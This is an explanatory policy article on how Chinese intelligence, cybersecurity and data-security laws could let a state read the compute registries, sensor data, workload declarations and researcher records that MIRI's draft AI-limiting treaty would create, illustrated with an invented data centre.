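# State access to AI treaty monitoring data under data localization and intelligence laws

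## What an AI treaty would record and who would hold the records

A treaty that limited the development of artificial intelligence would need a way to check that its members complied. The main proposals start with hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can count them and monitor how their owners use them. The resulting records would include lists of chips, camera footage, power readings, and statements about who used the chips and for what. Much of this material would be created inside the country under inspection, and many countries have laws that let police and intelligence agencies demand data held on their soil. State access to treaty monitoring data concerns how far these laws would apply and what a government could learn from the records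 about the firms and people in them.

No AI treaty with monitoring exists. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

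The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer their numbers as best guesses and admit that the political will to adopt the text is missing. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the same thresholds. The draft is specific enough to show which records a treaty might create and who would first hold them. How any national law would treat those records has to be inferred from the law's wording and how authorities have used it.

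### The limits in the draft

The draft restricts training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, and measures it in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no permission, while larger runs would need approval and monitoring. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would start below the level developers had already reached when MIRI published the draft. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that predate the agreement.

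Outsiders cannot easily see operations, so the draft also limits hardware. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, sixteen chips would reach the training threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need 730.7 days, about two years, to reach the 10²⁴ threshold. Scher and colleagues consider that pace slow enough to deter most people.

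Declarations would go to a treaty body, an international organisation that receives and checks monitoring data. The draft calls it the Coalition Technical Body. It sits under an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, each with a veto.

### The records and their authors

Everything else in the scheme depends on the compute registry, a list of AI chips. The host state, meaning the country where a monitored data centre stands, compiles it. Article V gives each government 120 days to find every cluster on its territory that is above the limit and send the treaty body a register, which it must update at least every 90 days. The entries give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

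To draw up the list, the authorities would order owners to report their chips and compare the answers with sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to see the complete sales records, while international inspectors might check limited samples. The government would therefore know more than the treaty body, without needing a surveillance law. It would learn mostly commercial information about which firms have how much computing capacity, and where. The connections between chips would also suggest what they are used for, because training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. Governments would also have to announce chip transfers 14 days ahead, so the authorities would see some companies' expansion plans before competitors did.

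Sensor data would come from equipment inside the building. Article VII provides for continuous on-site monitoring by methods the treaty body chooses. These may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips. Cameras would show who enters the machine halls and when. The article has no rule on where to store the footage and readings or on whether a copy stays in the country. Nuclear and chemical inspectors are familiar with this problem.

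Power and network readings can reveal a good deal about the work a data centre does. Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that measurements data centres already take can probably distinguish the training of a large model from inference, the everyday running of a finished one, and can show how much computing a job consumed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would likely be difficult to classify work from measures such as power consumption, but they assumed a well-resourced state that disguises its work to fool inspectors. A security service, meaning a state intelligence or internal security agency, might read the same data to learn about a data centre's customers. Heim and colleagues' estimate is the better guide for that use, because most customers have no reason to disguise anything.

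The data centre's operator writes the workload declaration, a statement of what the centre's chips did. The declaration would presumably also name the customer, because an inspector could hardly check it otherwise. The declarations go to the treaty body, which may arrange for someone to rerun part of the declared work and compare the results. A rerun needs the customer's code and data. Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

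The most revealing records would cover training runs above 10²² operations. Under Article IV, the host state must report each run to the treaty body before it starts, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The treaty body's staff may review the code and data there under supervision, but inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. That rule protects a company's secrets from foreign governments and keeps the material on the host state's territory, where its law applies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that training data may contain health records, trade secrets, banking details and classified information.

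Other records concern people. Article IX covers research that would make AI much more capable or undermine verification, and each government must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted topics. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, and the treaty body could monitor where they work. It could also place auditors inside organisations it considers high-risk. The researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, so one of its officials could hear every answer. The treaty body would compile the results into reports for the Executive Council, leaving out as much sensitive detail as it can. The group is small enough for a security service to follow each person individually. By the drafters' estimate, the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI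 conferences.

Article X covers whistleblowers, such as an engineer who reports a hidden data centre. The treaty body would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and each government would set up a domestic channel that connects to them. Governments may not retaliate, and both they and the treaty body must protect the whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary. However, an engineer who used the domestic channel would be submitting the report through a system run by the government it concerns.

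A sharing rule in the same article probably matters more than the channels. The treaty body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Taken literally, "everything" includes whistleblower reports. That conflicts with the duty to protect names, and the article has no rule for resolving the conflict. Washington and Beijing could therefore get the data without relying on domestic law, since each would be entitled to the treaty body's copy for sites at home and abroad. Members outside the council, such as Britain or Russia, would have no such right. They would have only what their own authorities had compiled and what they could obtain under their own laws.

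### An example site

The laws of China, Russia, the United States and Britain are easier to compare when applied to the same invented data centre. It is a commercial facility with 20,000 H100-equivalents, and its operator owns the building and the chips and rents out capacity. One tenant is a foreign biotechnology firm that trains models on unpublished laboratory results. Another is a news organisation that uses AI to sort through leaked documents. The chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts, at the H100's 700 watts each.

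Under the draft's timetable, monitoring of a site this large would begin on the first day of the agreement. By the draft's figures, 16 chips need 730.7 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 11,700 chip-days. A site with 20,000 chips could do the same work in 0.58 days, or about 14 hours, if the whole site worked on one job as efficiently as the small cluster would. The operator could therefore complete about 150 illegal runs in the 90 days between updates of the register. Monthly visits would be little better than these quarterly updates, so the cameras and meters would run continuously. They would collect data on every tenant because nobody can tell in advance which one will break the rules.

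An ordinary customer could easily cross the lower threshold. Suppose the biotechnology firm rents one chip in a hundred, or 200 chips. By the same arithmetic, it would pass 10²² operations after 14 hours of training. Before starting, it would have to open its code and laboratory data to inspection, unless the treaty body had made an exception for medical work, as Article IV allows. The news organisation mostly runs finished models and would have no training runs to report, but it would still appear in workload declarations and, indirectly, in sensor data. A security service looking for a leaker could use the operator's record of which machines each tenant rents to find the readings for the news organisation's machines, and see whether they suddenly became busy in the week after the documents went missing.

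### Three questions for each law

National laws bring data within a government's reach in several ways. Data localization requires certain data to be stored inside the country. This does not itself give anyone access, but it keeps a copy where domestic authorities can obtain it. Compelled access requires whoever holds the data to turn it over when an authority demands it. Under direct access, a security service takes the data through its own equipment, without asking the holder each time. One country can use all of these at once.

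Applied to the example site, any such law raises the same three questions:

1. Does the law reach the record?
2. Would the operator, the tenant or the treaty body learn of the access?
3. Does the treaty give the security service anything that it could not already obtain?

Whether a law applies to a record depends on who holds the record and where. A law that binds companies might cover the operator's workload declarations but not a sealed camera that belongs to the treaty body. Footage on a server at the site could fall under a law that does not apply to the copy at the treaty body's headquarters abroad.

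The biotechnology firm can move its work elsewhere in response to a state's search, and the treaty body can protest or collect less data, only if they learn of the search. With compelled access, the operator knows that a demand has arrived, but a secrecy rule may forbid it to warn the tenant. With direct access, even the operator may be unaware of a particular search.

A sceptic could object that the treaty adds nothing, because a closed state, where courts and the press do little to restrain the security services, can already search any data centre on its territory. Current business practice partly supports this objection. Heim and colleagues surveyed what data-centre operators collect for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention, and found that it covers much of what a treaty would require. Operators also give such records to governments that make an enforceable request. The table compares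 their findings with the contents of the draft.

| Subject | What operators usually hold already | What the draft treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | Names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Declarations of the work that the chips did |
| Chips | The hardware each tenant ordered and the hours of use | One national register with serial numbers and connections, updated every 90 days |
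| Activity in the building | Power use and network traffic between machines | Continuous measurement under the treaty body's control, and camera footage |
| Code and training data | Normally nothing | Both, for every run above 10²² operations |
| AI researchers | Nothing beyond ordinary customer records | Interviews and monitoring of employment |

A treaty would create new records, and in a standard form. Code and training data are the clearest case. Operators normally cannot inspect a tenant's code or data, by design, so a demand served on the operator would produce little. Under Article IV, somebody has to set out the same material for review before the training run begins. Today, an intelligence service that wanted to know which firms in the country were training models of a certain size would have to piece the answer together from each operator's billing files, where customers can fake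 many of the personal details. Treaty records would arrive in one format, and inspectors would already have checked them. The draft also makes regular reporting the rule for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Heim and colleagues thought that operators should in many cases keep their records to themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, with routine reporting for cases such as very large training runs.

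So the objection holds for the example site's location and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that even foreign intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the host state has the power company's figures. The objection is much weaker for training code, workload declarations and interviews, unless engineers find ways to let inspectors check such records without exposing the contents to the host. It also applies only to closed states, because a ready-made file is more useful to a security service that needs a legal basis for each search.

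Scher and colleagues concede that several elements of their plan could enable authoritarian abuse, including centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a private company will probably build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. If a treaty did expand a government's powers, they expect that multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency could limit misuse.

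The comparison with a world of uncontrolled superintelligence gives people who share that forecast a reason to sign a treaty, but it doesn't settle who may read the files. The proposed safeguards are relevant to that question, but they get only a couple of sentences. Apart from the whistleblower rules, which bind governments, the draft's confidentiality provisions mostly restrict the treaty body and its inspectors, and the access logs would record their reading of training data. Narrowly drawn new powers would help only if a security service relied on them. A service with an older, broader power to demand data could use that instead.

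## China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and it does not limit this duty to particular types of data. The law does not mention AI or treaty monitoring, so any application to treaty records is an inference.

Most commentary on the law concerns whether Beijing could make Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, spy on customers abroad. A data centre in China is an easier case for the authorities, and some of the points lawyers disputed about Huawei don't arise there.

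### Origin

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on 27 June 2017 after about three and a half weeks of public discussion, and it took effect the next day. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, described it as part of a package that included the Counter-Espionage Law (2014), the National Security Law and the Counterterrorism Law (both 2015), and the Cybersecurity Law and a law on foreign non-governmental organisations (both 2016). Du and Yu (2020) date the current version of the Intelligence Law to 27 April 2018, but the duty to assist is the same as in the 2017 text.

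China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. In 2026 China introduced supply chain security regulations and an Ethnic Unity and Progress Law that also covers foreigners abroad, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network.

The 2017 law was the first official authorisation of Chinese intelligence work, but the services had long done most of what it permits. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* lists several practices that observers had already seen, such as compelling citizens to cooperate, commandeering transport and setting up temporary operating sites. Tanner found that earlier statutes, especially the Counter-Espionage Law, had already let officers enter restricted premises and examine private records. A treaty clause that set aside only the National Intelligence Law would therefore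 leave these practices and several other legal bases for them in place.

### What the articles require and permit

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) has 32 articles. It gives powers to the state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local offices), the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence.

Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets of that work that they know. (One machine translation wrongly describes these secrets as "known to the public"; Tanner translates the phrase as "of which they are aware".) At the example site, the duty to assist would cover the operator's workload declarations. The duty of secrecy would stop the operator from warning the biotechnology firm that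 an intelligence officer had read the declarations.

The law does not define "organisation". A draft of 16 May 2017 required help from state organs, the armed forces, political parties, social organisations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens, but the final text refers only to "any organisation or citizen". Tanner saw the deletion of enterprises as a concession, though one of uncertain practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, saw it as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation. Carlsson's reading fits the wording better, since a company is an organisation in the ordinary sense and no article exempts companies.

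According to Carlsson, the law also covers foreign companies established in China, but not their parent companies abroad. If the biotechnology firm had a Chinese subsidiary, only the subsidiary would have to cooperate. On a plain reading, the law would also cover a treaty body with an office in China as an organisation, unless the treaty gave it immunity.

The main limit is Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Officers may not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets or personal information (Article 19), and the state punishes those who do (Article 31). Anyone may report an abuse, and the authority that receives the report must investigate and tell the complainant the result (Article 27).

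These rules would help the biotechnology firm if an officer sold its laboratory results to a competitor. They would help much less if an intelligence service read the results and kept them, because they ban disclosure and abuse of power, while other articles authorise the collection itself. The rules also apply mostly after the fact. Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or filing a lawsuit, and thought companies might have to complain to the same agencies that made the demand.

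Article 14 lets the services, while doing intelligence work in accordance with the law, seek "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation from the organisations and citizens concerned. Translators disagree about how strong this power is, because the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "demand", as Tanner translates it, or "request", as the Canadian publication does. The choice matters less because Article 7 already makes cooperation a duty. Article 14 names nobody outside the service who would judge what is necessary. It also doesn't restrict the help to existing files. An officer could ask an engineer at the example site to explain which machines the news organisation rents, or to watch them.

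Article 16 lets officers with the required approval and credentials enter restricted areas, question people, and read or take away files, materials and objects. It does not mention approval by a judge. Unlike Article 7, it applies to "individuals" and so, as Tanner pointed out, is not limited to Chinese citizens. Its wording would allow officers to enter the machine halls, question a foreign inspector and remove the storage drive of a treaty camera. The treaty and the diplomatic consequences might deter them, but the article has no exception for such equipment.

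Article 17 allows intelligence officers to take priority in using vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or to requisition them, and where necessary to install their own workplaces and equipment. They must afterwards return or restore what they used, pay for it and compensate for losses. In a data centre, officers could use this power to install the intelligence service's own server in a locked room. Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance", which covers electronic surveillance, after strict approval procedures that the law does not describe. Together, Articles 15 and 17 would allow something close to direct access, whereas Articles 14 and 16 provide for compelled access.

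Articles 28 and 29 set the same range of penalties for obstructing intelligence work and for leaking its secrets. The offender can be disciplined at work on the intelligence agency's recommendation, or the police or state security organs can themselves impose a warning or up to 15 days' detention. If the conduct amounts to a crime, the criminal law applies. An employee who told the treaty body about an intelligence officer's visit would therefore risk penalties at least as severe as those for obstructing the officer.

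### Defensive or offensive?

Tanner's main claim is that the law moved people's obligations "from intelligence 'defense' to 'offense'". The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 required companies and other organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, and the Intelligence Law also requires them to help China gather intelligence. The text supports this claim, since Article 2 directs intelligence work to inform major national decisions and to protect interests that include economic and social development, and Article 10 has the services operate at home and abroad. No article defines "intelligence", which Tanner contrasts with the detailed definitions and prohibitions in Executive Order 12333, the main American directive on intelligence gathering.

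Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied to such readings in the *Financial Times*. As quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), Gu accepted that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, but denied that it authorises "pre-emptive spying" and held that the work "must be defensive in nature". Article 11 gives Gu some support because it sets the services a defensive task. They must collect information about acts endangering China's security that foreigners commit, direct or fund, or in which foreigners and Chinese collude. However, no article limits the services to this task, and the aims in Article 2 are much wider.

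Gu's distinction would offer little protection for treaty data even if it were right. An officer whose only task was to catch spies would still be interested in a foreign firm with valuable research, a news organisation that handles leaked documents and a team of American inspectors, and reading the sensor data about them would count as defence.

Defenders of the law also rely on the phrase "in accordance with the law", which Article 7 attaches to the duty to help. On a strict reading, citizens have to cooperate only when the officer has a legal power to ask. This sensible reading counts against the most alarming accounts, such as The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece that described Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. No article creates a general duty to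 steal, and the duty to assist assumes that someone else is doing the intelligence work.

But the phrase is a weak limit in a data centre, because Articles 14 to 17 supply the legal powers it requires. Several of those powers depend on "relevant state regulations". Tanner expected that officials might keep the implementing regulations secret, which would make it very hard for an operator to check whether a demand complied with them.

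### Huawei's legal opinions

The most detailed defence of the law is a 37-page opinion by Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm that Huawei paid. Huawei filed the opinion with the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018. In *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) put the opinion's main claims to other lawyers.

Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a company's equipment. The Intelligence Law does not mention backdoors, but Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. The argument is even weaker for the example site, where the data are already in China and an officer would not need a backdoor. The lawyers Yang consulted thought that Huawei would find it especially hard to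 refuse a request for data stored in China, and one of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm, said that the company "cannot refuse".

The opinion also relied on the protection of companies' legitimate interests. Yang countered with the case of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo provided information on his emails. The case shows that the authorities could obtain a customer's data from a foreign company twelve years before the Intelligence Law and its Article 7 existed, and that the consequences for the customer could be severe. The sources of the news organisation at the example site would be in the same position.

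Zhong Lun further claimed that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* argued instead that the duty binds Chinese citizens and companies wherever they are. Carlsson agreed that it binds citizens abroad and argued that a Chinese parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. The dispute would affect Chinese citizens on the treaty body's staff, who might have relatives in China and see other countries' records at the body's headquarters, but it would not affect a data centre in China.

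Huawei then asked Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review Zhong Lun's work. In a letter to the British Parliament, Huawei cited Clifford Chance for the view that a company faces no sanctions for refusing to plant a backdoor (The Register, 2019). But Clifford Chance told Yang's newspaper that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law, though it found Zhong Lun's analysis sound. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* notes that the review itself carried a disclaimer saying it was not a legal opinion on the application of Chinese law, and that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also its deputy Party secretary.

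The claim about sanctions is hard to reconcile with Article 28, which punishes obstruction. Tanner noted that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. A company that politely declined might be safe, or an officer might treat its refusal as obstruction. According to Computer Weekly, Huawei's security chief told British MPs that the Chinese government had clarified the matter and that companies had no obligation to help. But in March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that organisations and citizens were obliged to assist national intelligence work. Zhang added that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad, but this assurance does not cover their operations inside China, where the Intelligence Law applies.

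Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, made a more basic objection. He accepted in Reynolds's *US Legal Expert* that Huawei's lawyers might be right about the wording of the law, but argued that the wording does not constrain the state, because Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and the Communist Party accepts no institution independent of its leadership. Huawei commissioned a rebuttal, which cited the Administrative Procedure Law, under which companies can sue government bodies, and a public database with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from official acts.

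Those cases are evidence that Chinese companies take agencies to court. They would answer Clarke if some of them concerned demands from an intelligence service, but the rebuttal, as Reynolds reports it, cited none that did. The American regulator, the FCC, sided with Clarke in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that barred the use of a federal subsidy fund for Huawei equipment. It concluded that pressure on Huawei could come through the Intelligence Law or outside the law, for instance through subsidies or threats. The FCC belonged to a government that had already restricted Huawei's products, so its agreement adds little independent weight. Clarke's argument is still more persuasive, because Huawei's side cited no case that would refute it.

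### Refusals and court cases

Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, apart from companies that left China entirely. An anonymous partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson conceded there was "no published precedent", but called this normal because such cases are rare. Carlsson's brief, published six years later, cites no refusal or challenge either.

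The lack of cases is very weak evidence of how often the services use the law. Even if they invoked Article 7 daily, no cases would appear as long as everyone complied, because compliance gives a court nothing to decide and Article 29 punishes people who reveal the secrets of intelligence work. Huawei's statement that no government had ever asked it to do such work is also weak evidence, because a company under a duty of secrecy could not lawfully have admitted to being asked.

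China does publicise other security cases. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, celebrated the revised law's first year with examples that included an alleged British spy. Carlsson also mentions several detentions of foreign professionals. The authorities therefore seem willing to publicise cases about people they accuse of spying, but not the help they obtain from everyone else.

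Neither Huawei's lawyers nor their critics cited a ruling in which a court cancelled or narrowed an intelligence demand. A treaty negotiator who relied on the safeguards in Article 8 to protect tenants would therefore be relying on its wording alone, with no known instance of its use.

### Parallel duties in other laws

The National Security Law of 2015 contains a similar duty and fills some of the gaps in the Intelligence Law. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 77 obliges citizens and organisations to report signs of acts that harm national security, provide evidence of them truthfully, give "necessary support and assistance" to the security, police and military organs, and keep state secrets. The law also names enterprises, which the drafters removed from the Intelligence Law. Article 11 makes them responsible for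 safeguarding national security, and Article 79 requires them to cooperate with security measures. Under Article 13, people who fail in their national security duties incur liability "according to the law". The article sets no penalty itself, but it makes Huawei's claim about sanctions seem even weaker.

The law also allows citizens and organisations to complain about unlawful acts by officials (Article 82) and requires exceptional measures that restrict citizens' rights to stay within the real needs of national security (Article 83). Its articles on citizens' rights, like those in the Intelligence Law, provide no way to have a court block a demand in advance.

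Article 52 of the same law, the most important provision for the compute registry, requires all state bodies to promptly report any information concerning national security that they obtain in their work. If Beijing regarded the registry as a national security matter, which seems likely, the ministry that compiled it would have to pass it on. The Ministry of State Security would then not need to request the data from operators, who would have no demand to contest.

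The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, imposes comparable duties for the narrower purpose of catching spies. Article 8 requires citizens and organisations to support and assist counter-espionage work and to keep its secrets. Article 32 requires anyone whom state security officers ask for evidence of espionage to provide it truthfully, and forbids them to refuse. The Intelligence Law does not expressly forbid refusal, so an officer who expected resistance at the example site would have a stronger legal position after opening an espionage inquiry.

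The revision also makes such an inquiry easier to justify. According to ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from American counter-intelligence officials, it broadened the definition of espionage, which used to cover only state secrets and intelligence. The definition now extends to any item or information with a bearing on national security, a term the law leaves undefined. Treaty records could easily fall within the new definition. China would presumably authorise the transfers that the treaty required, but an engineer who reported a hidden data centre to the treaty body would be sending unauthorised data on a sensitive subject to an organisation with many foreign staff. Chinese prosecutors could treat that report as espionage, even though the draft treaty forbids governments to retaliate against the person who made it.

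The bulletin also warns that the Intelligence Law may force Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist the intelligence services. Suppose one of them maintains the treaty body's cameras and meters at the example site. Articles 7, 14 and 16 suggest that officers could tell this employee to copy the footage and readings or hand over passwords, unless the treaty gave local staff an immunity that China respected. The operator, the tenants and the treaty body would probably not find out, because the employee would risk detention for telling them. The intelligence service would gain a continuous record of activity throughout the building without having to use its own equipment, as well as the help of someone with a legitimate reason to open the instruments.

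## China's data localization and data export laws

Intelligence officers can use their powers most easily on data that are physically in China. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law require certain data to be stored there, oblige companies to help the police and the Ministry of State Security, and make many data exports depend on government approval. They could therefore expose an AI treaty's records to the Chinese state and delay or stop the transfer of those records to the treaty body. Neither law mentions such a treaty, so this is an inference from their wording and from how regulators have treated commercial data.

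### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017, and an amended version has been in force since 1 January 2026. The amendment raised many article numbers by two. The localization rule, which older commentary cites as Article 37, is now Article 39, and the duty to support the security organs has moved from Article 28 to Article 30. Zhang (2026), writing for the US Library of Congress, notes that the article on the liability of foreign organisations also moved, from 75 to 77.

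Article 39 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, as translated by CSET (2026), requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store in China any personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate in their operations there. If they truly need to send such data abroad for business, they must first pass a security assessment, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Hong Kong and Macao count as abroad, so storing the data at a treaty office in Hong Kong would not meet the requirement. Apple said it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data into the country in 2018 to comply with Chinese law.

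Article 33 defines critical infrastructure loosely, as fields such as telecommunications and information services, energy and finance, plus anything else whose failure or leakage could severely endanger national security or the public interest. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the exact scope. The example site could plausibly qualify as an information service, but the article is unclear on this.

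Article 30 applies much more broadly because it binds every network operator, meaning the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. They must give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security organs that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. The law does not define this support, but the ordinary sense of the words could include unlocking stored readings. The treaty body might have the same duty, because the law defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores or transmits information, and a set of linked cameras and meters fits that definition. Only an immunity in the treaty would clearly exempt the owner of that equipment.

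Article 23 also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. A security service interested in the news organisation could therefore review six months of logs without relying on a treaty. The sceptic's objection that monitoring adds nothing in a closed state is thus stronger for network traffic than for camera footage.

Article 32 could protect tenants because it allows government departments to use what they learn through cybersecurity protection work only for cybersecurity, and officials who break the rule face discipline. That might stop an internet regulator from passing the biotechnology firm's details to an official in another ministry who backs a rival. It wouldn't restrict a security service that obtained the data under its own powers. The article also conflicts with the National Security Law, which requires all state bodies to report information that concerns national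 security.

### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers any record of information, whether electronic or on paper. Article 21, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), grades data by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, leaked or misused them. Important data require special protection. "Core" data, which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, require even stricter management. A national coordinating body oversees the catalogues of important data, but each region and ministry draws up its own.

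In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, explained the term "important data" in a Q&A. According to SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*, it covers data in particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose compromise could directly threaten national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Because scale matters, the power readings of one building might be harmless while the same readings for every large data centre in China might qualify.

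Article 30 requires holders of important data to send regulators periodic risk assessments that state the types and amounts they hold. Rules in force since 20 August 2026 make the assessment annual, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the CAC and the industry ministry. If a ministry classified sensor data as important, the operator would have to tell the authorities each year what types and amounts of data it held.

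Under Article 35, when the police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate crimes, they must go through strict approval procedures, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. DigiChina's *Translation* of the 2020 draft notes that the text outlined these procedures without detailing them. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a later guide for foreign companies by Zhong Lun, the law firm that wrote Huawei's opinion, fills part of the gap by quoting enforcement rules. Under these rules, the head of a state security organ at city level or above approves an inspection of documents or data, and officers then present a written notice, which the holder of the data signs. This procedure for compelling access involves no judge.

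A company can ask the officers about the scope and purpose of a demand, and it can contest a penalty. It has 60 days to apply to the next higher state security organ, and it can sue within 15 days of that organ's decision. Neither step normally suspends the penalty. These routes qualify Tanner's finding that the National Intelligence Law provides no way to sue, but Zhong Lun describes them as remedies for a company already penalized. An operator that hands over the readings has no penalty to appeal, and the biotechnology firm may never hear of the demand.

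Article 36 prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. The authorities handle foreign requests for such data under the relevant laws and treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity.

An operator caught between a Chinese officer and a foreign inspector faces higher maximum fines for sending data abroad illegally than for refusing the officer. Refusing to cooperate under Article 35 carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000). Giving data to a foreign law enforcement body without approval can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and illegally exporting important data up to 10 million (about $1.5 million). The authorities can also close the business. Refusal is still risky despite the smaller fine,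 because other laws allow detention of people who obstruct intelligence work.

### Permission to export

The security assessment began in September 2022. Under the original measures, a company had to apply to the CAC through the provincial regulator before exporting any important data. A company that operated critical infrastructure or handled the personal information of at least a million people also had to apply before exporting personal information.

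In its 2025 answers, translated by SESEC, the CAC says that many countries regulate data flows and that the Chinese system is meant to keep them secure and free while supervising data that involve national security and public policy. Data that are neither personal nor important can leave without approval. ODNI describes the motive less favorably in its bulletin, as a belief in Beijing that weak government control over outgoing information is a security risk. The two accounts are compatible, and the CAC's has some force for treaty data. A list of every large AI cluster, with its connections, would help a foreign military choose targets, and an American official might well object to sending the equivalent list to Beijing.

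On 22 March 2024 the CAC relaxed the system with new rules, which Hao (2024) translated as *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*. The change that matters most for treaty data is that companies need not apply for an assessment of important data unless an authority has notified them, or announced publicly, that their data belong in that category (CMS, *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions*). Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) adds that a company faces no penalty for having failed to identify such data before then. After a notice, it has two months to apply if it wants to continue exporting.

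The rules also made it easier to export personal information. According to Deloitte's *Cross-Border Data Flow Regulations*, an ordinary company that exports the personal information of between 100,000 and a million people in a year, or the sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000, can use a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate instead of an assessment. Operators of critical infrastructure generally still need a security review to send personal information or important data overseas, according to *New data rules boost digital economy* (Cao, 2024).

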